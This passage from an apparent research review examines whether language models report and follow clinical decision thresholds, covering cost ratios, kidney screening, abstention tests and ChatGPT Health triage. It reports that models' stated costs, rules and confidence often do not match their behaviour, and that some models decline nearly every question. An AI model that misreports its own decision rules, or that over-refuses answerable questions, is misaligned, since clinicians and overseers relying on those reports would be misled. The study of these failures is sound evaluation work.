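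Llama's reported costs explain its decisions about as well as its fitted costs do. This is weak evidence that its self-report is accurate, because even the fitted costs explain only 61% of its decisions, so there is less of a rule for it to report. DeepSeek's reports became less accurate when it saw the patient, and on diabetes the match fell from 34% to 9%. Averaged over all the models, the match was about 45% whether or not they saw the patient.

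The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers scored them on the same decisions used to fit them. But with only three adjustable numbers and at least 200 decisions, overfitting probably adds no more than a percentage point or two. That could explain Llama's gap between the costs reported for each patient and the fitted costs, but not the gaps of 17 to 58 points in the other models.

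The fitted column may also err in the other direction, by understating how well a single rule could describe the model. In 3 of the 16 pairs of model and task, the costs reported for the whole task matched the decisions better than the fitted costs did. On infant colic, for instance, Llama's decisions matched its reported costs 66% of the time and its fitted costs 60%. This can happen because the software looks for the costs that make the decisions most probable, which are not always the costs that match the most decisions.

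### Why constant deferral distorts the scores

Some of the models deferred almost every time under the plain prompt, but Yamin and colleagues give no score for a rule that always defers, so the fitted percentages are hard to judge. If DeepSeek deferred on 70% of patients, always deferring would score 70%, and the 73.1% in the table would be only about three points better.

Diabetes is probably the worst case. The fitted costs match 98.6% of GPT-5's decisions at minimal reasoning, the highest score under the plain prompt, while its reported costs match none. In the companion study of stated beliefs, Yamin and colleagues found that no model's choices on diabetes shifted reliably as its stated probability rose, as one would expect if the models chose the same action for almost every patient. If GPT-5 deferred on 98.6% of a thousand answers, its fitted ratio would rest on only 14 diagnoses, so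 it may be the least informative ratio despite its high score.

The reported costs have the opposite problem. If a model exaggerates the cost of deferring, the rule implied by its reported costs seldom defers. Suppose it reports costs of 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed case and 0.9 for a deferral. Deferring is better than diagnosing no disease only when the probability of disease is above 0.9 / 5, or 18%, and better than diagnosing disease only when that probability is below 1 − 0.9, or 10%. No probability satisfies both conditions, so the reported rule never defers. If the model actually defers on 95% of patients, the rule can match at most 5% of its decisions, even if the reported ratio of 5 between the costs of a missed case and a false alarm is exactly right.

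A low match therefore shows that the reported costs as a whole do not describe the model's behaviour, but it does not show which of them is wrong. Leaving out diabetes shrinks the average gap between reported and fitted costs from 28 points to 18. The researchers could still fit an ordinary treatment-style threshold to the model's forced yes-or-no answers, which they collected for every patient, including those on whom it deferred. The triage study, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, avoids the problem by using a two-way decision, to refer or not.

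### What the prompts asked

The models may also have interpreted the cost and decision questions as being about different things. The cost prompts were about what the costs "should be", and one concerned a system still to be designed. A person could sincerely recommend a ratio of 10 for a hospital's new software while acting on a ratio of 3 herself. A test of self-knowledge would need a prompt about the costs the model itself would apply when diagnosing.

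A bigger worry is that the decision prompt asked whether the patient was *likely* to have the disease, which many people would take to mean a probability above 50%. A model that interpreted it that way would produce a fitted ratio of about 1, whatever costs it assigned to errors. If asked separately how much worse a missed case should count than a false alarm, the same model might reasonably answer 5 or 10. The "exaggeration" would then come from the prompt's wording. A better prompt would ask whether to take an action that has consequences, such as starting treatment.

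"Can you make a decision?" also differs from "Would you refer this patient for further testing?", because a model may answer no to the first when nobody has told it the costs. That would be a good answer by the standard of *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026), in which one exercise requires the model to say whether the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a missed case, both or neither is missing, and to choose an action only if it has both costs.

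A smaller flaw could have directly affected how often models deferred. Each decision prompt ended with a sample answer to show the format. The sample contained "Can decide: No" in the plain prompt, but "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that supplied a probability or a set of costs. Some models may have copied the sample's content as well as its format, which would make them defer more under the plain prompt.

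The reported ratios are still not safe to rely on, because a hospital that asked these models for a cost ratio and then used their diagnoses would be misled. But the study gives weaker evidence that models lack knowledge of their own priorities, because its questions were not quite about those priorities.

### Adding a probability or costs to the prompt

Yamin and colleagues also gave the models extra information before the decision: the model's own probability from an earlier conversation, a reference probability calculated from patient data or from the expert's network, or a set of costs to follow. The table shows how often the decisions matched costs fitted separately to each prompt.

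| Model | Plain prompt | Own probability | Reference probability | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

When given a probability, the models followed a far more regular rule. That rule may not have been the one they reported, because the researchers fitted new costs for each prompt. A model that said yes whenever the probability was above 50% could therefore score 100%, whatever costs it had reported.

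The models also made more diagnoses and deferred less, as if deferring now carried a higher penalty. That is odd when the added number is the model's own estimate, which adds no new information about the patient. The changed sample answer may partly explain this. The exception to the general improvement on diabetes was GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, whose match fell from 98.6% to 72% when its own probability was added. This would make sense if it had been deferring on nearly every patient and then started to make diagnoses.

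Yamin and colleagues tried to predict how much the reference probabilities would reduce the harm from bad decisions, to test whether the probabilities had changed the models' effective costs. Predictions that assumed unchanged costs failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual reductions. Predictions that used costs fitted to the new decisions had a correlation of 0.75. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results they were used to predict. Even so, an auditor should not assume that a threshold measured without a displayed risk score still applies once the hospital's software displays one.

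Supplying costs usually moved the fitted ratios in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 at high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, meaning that its ratio moved between 80% and 120% of the required distance. At minimal reasoning, its ratios most often moved too little, and Llama's most often moved too far. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's did so more often than any other model's. Predicted and actual reductions in harm correlated at 0.56 when the prediction assumed that the model adopted the supplied costs exactly, and at 0.91 when it used the costs fitted afterwards.

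Mentioning costs affected the stated probabilities too, even though the chance of disease does not depend on how bad a mistake would be. When the researchers included costs in the probability question, the answers typically shifted by 11 percentage points for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 22 for Llama, compared with about 10 when they repeated the plain question. For every model except Llama, the probabilities given with costs also captured less of the information in the decisions than those given without costs. An auditor should therefore ask for the probability without mentioning costs, as Yamin and colleagues did in their main analysis.

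### Reports about other rules and behaviour

Models also break stated rules much simpler than a cost ratio. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models how they would respond to 45 categories of harmful request, then sent them such requests in separate conversations. Llama 3.3's stated rule for 36 of the categories was to refuse every request, but its behaviour in those categories matched the rule only 21% of the time. Overall consistency was 0.80 for o4-mini, a reasoning model, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for Llama.

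These scores depend heavily on reworded requests, which outnumbered the originals by 20 to 1. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests and 23% of the reworded ones. A rule with no exceptions should cover both, so the failures are real, but they partly reflect how easily rewording defeats a model's safety training. The scoring also counted any substantial answer that contained none of 48 set phrases as compliance with the request, so an unusually worded refusal would count as a broken rule. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, classified the stated rules, although Mittal describes the classifier as external to those four.

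In 13 of the 45 categories, o4-mini's description was too vague to test, and Mittal left those categories out of the model's score. A clinical model that answered "it depends on the patient" whenever its threshold was hard to state could get a high adherence score in the same way. An audit should publish the share of unusable reports next to the score.

More specific questions seem to produce more useful reports. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires and then measured their risk-taking, their honesty about how confident they were, their implicit bias and their sycophancy, or tendency to go along with others' views. Excluding implicit bias, the models' stated intentions for a particular task correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average, which is within the usual range for people. A general personality questionnaire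 predicted almost nothing. For implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more of them.

In those tests, the models' questionnaire answers were still in context when they acted. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy, though they still predicted honesty and implicit bias. A clinical model that states a threshold and then applies it in the same conversation may therefore look more reliable than it will be in a hospital, where the documentation and the daily recommendations come from separate sessions. Correlation is also a weaker test than adherence, because a model that always reported half its operative threshold would show a perfect correlation even though every report was false.

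### Reports of what drove a decision

Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from asking models how much weight they give each feature of a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two imaginary drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the most important feature. They fitted weights to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested the weights on 100 new ones. Across this and two similar experiments on public policy and software, the weights predicted 80% of the new choices. In 61% of cases, the model named the feature that had the most influence according to the weights.

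Many of the mismatches occurred when the two leading features had nearly equal influence. The named and fitted features disagreed in 42% of those cases, but in only 11% of cases where one feature clearly dominated. When they disagreed, the fitted weights were usually the better guide to what influenced the choice. Freedman and Toni tested this by removing one feature at a time in 314 such cases. Removing the feature identified by the weights changed the choice in 59% of cases, against 36% for the feature the model named. GPT-5-mini was more accurate with reasoning turned on in all three experiments, reaching 72% on drugs and 85% on policy.

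Training can improve these reports considerably. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five features, such as the ceiling height of a flat, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. The training examples showed only the choices. After training, the weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used to choose at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before training.

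The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports, which raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights the models had not practised reporting. More importantly for an auditor, reports also improved for choices that no one had trained the models to make. The correlations for those choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people. They do not claim that the models produce these reports by introspection, which an audit would not require.

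A developer could try the same with a clinical model by fitting its cost ratios for many diseases, training it to report them, and testing its reports on diseases left out of the training. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained, so the developer would still have to check how far the reported thresholds were from the operative ones. Plunkett and colleagues also did not test medical choices or uncertain outcomes.

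### Reports that these studies did not test

None of the studies of self-report above asked a clinical model for a testing threshold and a test-treatment threshold and then scored its decisions against them. The costs in the revealed-preference study imply both thresholds, but the models never stated either as a probability. If they had, the stated thresholds might have been quite different from the implied ones. The clinicians in the tuberculosis studies gave much higher thresholds when asked directly than their own estimates of harm implied, and a model's stated threshold could be just as inconsistent with its cost ratio.

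Other recent work applies the treatment threshold to language models but supplies the costs. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), for example, examines whether open-weight models respond to a specified trade-off in the right direction and by the right amount. This tests an instructed threshold, and a model could pass while misreporting the threshold it uses when nobody supplies one.

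GPT-5 is the newest model in the revealed-preference study. Smolin and Wilder tested the later GPT-5.6, but on thresholds supplied in the prompt. GPT-5's reported costs matched its decisions much better at high reasoning than at minimal reasoning, so newer reasoning models may well report their costs more accurately. Repeating the study with better prompts would be a cheap way to find out, since the original cost roughly $10,000 in model access fees.

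## Whether models follow a threshold they are given

A hospital can write a threshold into the prompt, for example "recommend screening if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%", and check the model's decisions against it. An instructed threshold is easier to audit than a reported one because the auditor knows exactly which number the model should apply. GPT-5's decisions may have failed to match its reported costs partly because it was asked what the costs "should be", which left doubt about which numbers applied. The auditor can also instruct 5%, then 10%, then 20%, and check whether the operative threshold moves each time, as it should.

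To follow the instruction, a model must have a usable probability, compare it with the threshold, and do so however the rule is worded. A single wrong decision doesn't show which of these failed. Suppose a model told to treat patients at or above a 10% risk states a 15% risk for a patient and advises against treatment. It may have based its decision on a different, worse estimate. It may have had the 15% estimate but never compared it with 10%. Or a phrase such as "unnecessary treatment" in the prompt may have made it less likely to recommend treatment for any patient.

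### One threshold in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models the records of 500 people from a US health survey and asked whether each person should be screened for chronic kidney disease. The instructions set thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, each worded as a probability, a cost ratio and a bet. For example, the 10% threshold was also worded as a cost ratio of 9 and as a bet that gains 9 points if the person has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

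Each model also decided without a stated threshold, gave a numerical probability and answered two coarser questions about likelihood, which made 16 answers per patient. The researchers assume that all 16 depend on a single hidden number, z, which they call the model's latent belief. They also assume that the stated probability varies randomly around an average of z. For each combination of wording and threshold, they fit a separate logistic regression of the decisions on z to estimate the operative threshold. An auditor could use a single stated probability in place of z, but inferring z from many answers reduces the effect of one odd probability. Because the scale of z comes from what the model states, not from who turns out to have kidney disease, the method measures adherence rather than calibration.

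Smolin and Wilder plot the fitted thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, had thresholds closest to the instructed ones, and they hardly changed with the wording. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and shifted with the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the same rule in another form. This could be ordinary risk aversion, as Smolin and Wilder point out. Even so, two hospitals with the same policy could get different screening decisions because one stated the policy as a percentage and the other as a bet.

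A stricter check is whether decisions under two wordings predict the decisions under the remaining one. For this the researchers used one equation for all the wordings:

logit Pr(screen) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(instructed threshold))

A model that followed every instruction exactly would have an α of 0 and a very large β. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the unseen decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of their variation. They were about as accurate when the equation came from other tasks, such as identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a party game. For weaker models, the shared equation predicted much worse than separate equations did.

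Few auditors will want to ask 16 questions about every patient. Smolin and Wilder measured how well a single stated probability could replace all the other answers, using concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5, so if all the other answers together scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.86, the probability would retain 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, of the performance above guessing. For the best models, the stated probability retained more than 90%. It was a much poorer substitute for weak models, which need auditing most.

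All four instructed thresholds were at or below one third, where a missed case counts for more than a false alarm. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would withhold a toxic drug until the probability of disease reached 80%.

### Costs that reach the model but not the decision

A model can fail to follow a cost ratio even when its internal activity contains both the ratio and the patient's risk. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports tests of Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The models read 768 women's records, each with eight facts such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and classified each woman's risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. The prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, which ranged from a missed case being 20 times as costly as a false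 alarm, through equal costs, to a false alarm being 20 times as costly as a missed case.

The researchers recorded the log-odds that the model's next word would be HIGH rather than LOW, which can reveal shifts too small to change the answer. Their mirror test makes two comparisons. In the first, a missed case goes from being 2 times as bad as a false alarm to 20 times as bad. This lowers the correct threshold from 33% to 5%, so the log-odds of HIGH should rise. In the second, a false alarm goes from being 2 times as bad as a missed case to 20 times as bad. This raises the correct threshold from 67% to 95%, so the log-odds of HIGH should fall. If the model reacts only to the larger number, the log-odds will move in the same direction both times.

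The table gives the average shifts for the two larger models under three phrasings. In the original phrasing, "the cost of a false negative" was a given number of times "the cost of a false positive".

| Model and phrasing | Missed case, 2 to 20 times (should rise) | False alarm, 2 to 20 times (should fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B, "times as costly" | +0.18 | +0.04 |
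| Llama 70B, "-fold more serious" | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Qwen 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Qwen 32B, "times as costly" | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| Qwen 32B, "-fold more serious" | −1.45 | +0.08 |

The two larger models moved correctly in both comparisons, but only under the original phrasing. The smaller models failed under every phrasing, so only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. The worst result came from Qwen 32B under the "-fold more serious" phrasing. When the prompt called a missed diagnosis 20-fold instead of 2-fold more serious, the model became less inclined to answer HIGH, and it moved in the right direction for only 2 of the 768 patients.

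With only two ratios on each side, a model could get the right answer by luck, so the coherence test uses all five (2, 3, 5, 10 and 20). For each patient, a rank correlation measures whether the log-odds tend to move the right way as the ratio changes. Under the original phrasing, the correlation was positive on both sides for 78% of patients with Llama 70B and 85% with Qwen 32B. No other combination of model and phrasing exceeded 38%.

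The count of 2 out of 12 depends somewhat on the ratios compared. With a ratio of 10 instead of 20, Llama 70B's average shifts are in the right direction under all three phrasings, which raises the count to 4. Neither test checks the size of the shifts. If a model follows the logistic rule with slope b, a tenfold change in the cost ratio should shift its log-odds by b × ln 10, or about 2.3b, on each side. Llama 70B's shifts under the original phrasing imply slopes of 0.31 on one side and 0.11 on the other. Unless its response to risk is far from a straight line, at least one of these shifts is the wrong size, even though this case passed.

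To see what information the models had, the researchers averaged the models' internal activity over each of two groups of prompts and used the difference to classify new patients. This recovered the patient's diabetes risk about as well as conventional statistical models do from the same data. It also recovered which error the prompt had called worse. In the early layers that means little, because the two kinds of prompt are worded differently. In Llama 70B, however, this information remained perfectly readable until about the layer where the decision itself became readable. The change in activity from "2 times" to "20 times" was largely the same whichever error the number described, so the models seem to have represented the size of the number more than how bad a particular error was.

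Some of the failure may come from asking whether a patient's risk is "high". A doctor asked that could reasonably ignore how harmful a false alarm would be, since that doesn't change the risk. Asking "Should this patient have a blood test?" would be fairer, and the researchers plan to add explicit actions in later work. But the question can't explain why rewording the ratio reversed Qwen 32B's response, because all the phrasings ended with the same question.

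### Declining to answer

Many clinical systems can pass a difficult case to a human. Similarly, a model taking a general-knowledge test can decline a question, and its prompt can set how sure it must be to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 small models on such questions, using three successive training stages of each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the prompt, Moon told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold, and that abstaining would earn a fraction of a correct answer's credit equal to that threshold.

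For 500 of the questions, Moon also added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt. The table gives the average share of questions the models declined to answer.

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it. With the line, the models declined almost every question whatever the threshold, so someone who looked only at the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were following a demanding rule.

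Abstention had little room to rise from 93%. But Moon also tested other open models, and in four that declined only 38 to 66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points. Without the line, the small models declined only 24% of questions at the 50% threshold. They should have declined nearly all of them if they put nearly every answer below 50%, which would make declining correct at all three thresholds. Adding the line should not change their confidence, because a sentence about the form of the reply contains no evidence about whether an answer is right.

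Decisions on individual questions were further evidence against a fixed rule. A model that declines a question at a 75% threshold should not answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the model, had at least one such reversal across five thresholds. Some reversals could come from random variation in the decisions, or from the stated threshold changing the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

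The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, made the opposite mistake and almost never declined to answer. The prompt awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, with λ between 0.1 and 100. The best rule is to answer only when the probability of being correct is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for 100. The prompt didn't state these thresholds, so the models had to work them out. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either.

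The prompt may have encouraged this by asking the model to "provide your best answer". However, a second version that told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if they were not confident enough, made almost no difference. With penalties of 10 or more on a very hard set of expert questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, far below any of the required thresholds. Its decisions agreed with the best rule for its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

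Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement in that group, 62%, but because it was badly overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 85% and differed from its actual accuracy by about 73 percentage points. A model that reports 95% confidence in a wrong answer still follows the rule if it answers at a penalty of 10. An auditor who reported adherence without calibration would therefore have ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first.

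### Telling the three failures apart

A model may fail to follow a threshold because its probabilities are unusable. An auditor can test for this by having ordinary software apply the instructed threshold to the model's stated probabilities. If the results are still poor, the probabilities are at fault. This step raised the scores of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, but on the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten still averaged below the zero they would have earned by declining every question. The models had failed to use their stated confidence, and that confidence was also not accurate enough for these questions.

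Moon asked each of the 12 small models whether its own answer was true, read the probability it assigned to "True" as the next token, and recalibrated that probability on questions with known answers. Software then let an answer through only if the recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold. Averaged over the models, the software let through answers to 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, 71% of those answers were correct. With the "I abstain" line, the same models answered only 7% of questions at that threshold, so they declined many questions that their recalibrated probabilities would have justified answering.

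Software ensures that a stricter threshold never lets through more answers, but not that those answers are good. At a threshold of 75%, the software's advantage over the "I abstain" line was too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage also depended on calibrating with questions similar to those being tested. Moon calibrated the software on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, the software let through answers to 29% of the PopQA questions. Its score implies that only about 52% of those answers were correct, and declining every question would have scored better. When the software was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it withheld too many answers, which did less damage. A hospital that puts a cutoff on a model's probabilities could have the same problem with patients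 unlike those it used for calibration.

A model may fail to compare the probability with the threshold. An auditor can test for this by supplying the probability, so the model doesn't have to estimate it. Moon showed each model a question and the model's own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct (from 20% to 95%), gave the threshold, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. If the answer has an 80% chance of being correct, the model should submit it when the threshold is 50% and abstain when the threshold is 90%. If the chance is 20%, the model should abstain at both thresholds.

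Moon measures how much less often a model submits answers at the 90% threshold than at the 50% threshold. The score is this drop when the rule requires a change (stated probabilities of 60 to 85%) minus the drop when it requires no change (20%, 40% and 95%). A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small models averaged 0.037. A model with all its thresholds in the right place but a gentle slope (b = 1) would have scored 0.22, so indecision alone cannot explain so low a score.

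Fitted curves put the final version of OLMo 3's operative thresholds at 55%, 64% and 68% when the instructed thresholds were 50%, 75% and 90%. Its threshold rose with the instructed one, but by much less. The final version of Tulu 3 had thresholds of about 11%, 7% and 5%, so it became slightly more willing to answer as the rule got stricter. Those figures are extrapolations below the lowest probability Moon supplied, and Tulu 3 gave its own confidence about as much weight as the supplied number. Yet when Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only the two numbers, the Tulu 3 models scored between 0.30 and 0.51. They could apply the rule to some extent in the abstract, but mostly did not when their own answer was present.

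A clinical version of this test is easy to write: "This patient's probability of embolism is 15%. Treat at 10% or above." The auditor should keep the full case in the prompt, since removing it may make the task too easy. Even if a model passes, it may barely respond to a threshold on ordinary questions. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, the stricter threshold raised their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

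An auditor can test whether a model responds only to the wording of a rule by changing the words while keeping the threshold fixed, then changing the threshold while keeping the words fixed. If only the wording affects the model's behavior, the model is not following the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, Moon's models declined 10% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 35% under another. They declined 55% when told only that they could say "I don't know", with no threshold.

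Training a model to follow thresholds may not fix this problem. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or decline correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, which it had not seen in training, it answered fewer questions than at 50% (17% against 31%), when it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%). But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share answered at 75% from 5% to 93%. A hospital could easily add such a line to shorten recommendations, without suspecting that it would stop the model from following the threshold.

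### Model size, reasoning and task

The kidney-screening result looks much better than the others, and the studies differ in several ways at once.

| Task | Models | Reasoning before the decision | Instructed threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen for kidney disease | Nine, up to GPT-5.6 | Requested | 5% to 33%, in three wordings | Strongest model close to the instruction |
| Classify diabetes risk | Four, 7 to 70 billion parameters | None, one-word answer | Implied by cost ratios, 5% to 95% | 2 of 12 model-phrasing pairs correct |
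| Answer or decline trivia | 12 small models, plus larger ones | Mostly not requested | 50% to 90%, stated | Almost no response to the threshold |
| Answer or decline exam questions | Ten, including GPT-5-mini | Allowed | Implied by penalties, up to 99% | Almost no abstention |

A model's capability clearly affects how well it follows a threshold. In Smolin and Wilder's study, stronger models followed the threshold better when given the same tasks and prompts as weaker ones. Only the larger models ever passed the mirror test at 20 against 2. In Moon's test with supplied probabilities, OLMo 2 scored 0.01 at 7 billion parameters and 0.25 at 32 billion, while Qwen3 scored 0.15 at 8 billion and 0.46 at 14 billion.

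Capable models can also do badly when given a threshold. Moon cites an earlier experiment in which Kalai and colleagues gave the same abstention rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each scored worse than it would have by declining every question. Either they did not raise their operative thresholds far enough or they were too confident in their answers, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

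Reasoning probably helps, because a model that writes before it decides can write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold, which a model limited to the word HIGH or LOW has no room to do. The best evidence comes from running the same model at different levels of reasoning, as Yamin and colleagues did with GPT-5 in their study of revealed preferences. When they supplied costs, the model's fitted ratio moved the wrong way half as often at high reasoning as at minimal reasoning. Reasoning was not enough for OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model that Moon tested on 100 questions. It declined 35% of them at a threshold of 75% and 38% at 90%, a difference that could easily be chance.

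The task may matter as much as either. In the kidney study, the probability concerned a patient, the action was explicit and the thresholds were low. In the abstention studies, the probability concerned the model's own answer, and many models are badly overconfident about their answers. The thresholds were also often above 90%, where a modest overestimate is enough to reverse the decision. DeepSeek V3.2 was tested in both the kidney study and Wang and colleagues' study, so comparing its results could have shown how much the task matters for a single model. But Smolin and Wilder plot thresholds only for three other models.

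The kidney study is the most relevant to a hospital that wants a model to recommend tests at a low threshold, and its result for the strongest model is encouraging. The abstention studies are more relevant to a rule such as "make the diagnosis yourself only if you are 95% sure, and otherwise refer the case to a doctor". A model could follow the first instruction well and the second badly, so the hospital should test them separately.

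## Emergency triage as a worked case

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for personal health questions. Two days later, a team from Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it recognised emergencies. The team published its vignettes and the product's answers, and other researchers have since used them to study in detail the decision whether to send a patient to the emergency department.

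### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 960 prompts built from 30 clinical scenarios. Each scenario has two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that adds findings such as vital signs and test results. Each version has 16 variants, which differ in the patient's race and sex, in whether they include an anchoring remark, and in whether they include an obstacle to getting care.

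Three physicians on the team independently judged which level of care was right for each vignette: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the vignettes, they accepted two adjacent levels. The prompt asked the product for a short explanation, the letter for one of these levels, and a confidence percentage. The product had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

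ChatGPT Health referred 31 of the 64 clear emergencies (48%) to the emergency department. In the other 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The table shows which cases it referred.

| Correct level of care | Responses | Sent to the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency: worsening asthma | 32 | 4 |
| Emergency: diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 27 |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 35 |
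| Either a few weeks or 24 to 48 hours | 64 | 15 |
| Emergency, added later: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | 128 | 128 |

The 50 unnecessary referrals in the table are about 10% of the 512 responses for patients who clearly had no emergency. The product seems to have sent nobody to hospital who could safely stay at home, but Healthcare Brew (2026) reported this of all patients without an emergency.

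The 48% figure comes from only two conditions, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In the published peer reviews, a referee raised the small number of emergencies, and the team responded by testing four textbook emergencies. The product caught all four, and including them raises the share caught to 83%. The failures are still serious. In the version with test results, the asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the patient's carbon dioxide level was rising. The product treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. In ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it sometimes named the condition correctly but still advised waiting a day or two to see a doctor.

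The study cannot show what threshold the product used, because the prompt did not ask for the probability of an emergency. The confidence percentage is not a substitute for that probability. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found no clear relationship between confidence and accuracy within a vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

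### A curve for each model

Yamin and colleagues collected the missing probabilities from models they could query. They used GPT-5-mini, which the Mount Sinai team's log lists as the product's base model, along with GPT-5.4, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4, and two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. They ran each model at three reasoning settings, for a total of 18 configurations. For the main analysis, they dropped the 384 prompts for which the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That left 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies.

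The probabilities and the yes-or-no decisions about emergency care came from separate queries. The probabilities alone are enough to draw a trade-off curve, which plots the share of emergencies referred against the share of other patients referred at every possible cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 20%, for example, would raise both shares or leave them unchanged.

The model's yes-or-no decisions then add a single point. If they follow a fixed threshold on the stated probability, the point lies on the curve, and its position shows how the model trades missed emergencies against false alarms. If the point lies below the curve, some threshold on the stated probability would have caught more emergencies with the same number of false alarms.

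The models ranked these patients well, with areas under the curve between 0.95 and 0.99. The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. With no instructions about priorities, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94 to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%.

These areas depend on few distinct patients. The 64 emergencies are variants of four vignettes, and the 512 other cases are variants of 32. If the variations made no difference, there would be only 128 pairs of an emergency and another case to rank, and an area of 0.95 would mean that about six were in the wrong order. Many of the pairs are easy, such as ketoacidosis against a sore throat. If all the errors involved the ten vignettes that called for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, the area for emergencies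 against those ten would be only 0.84.

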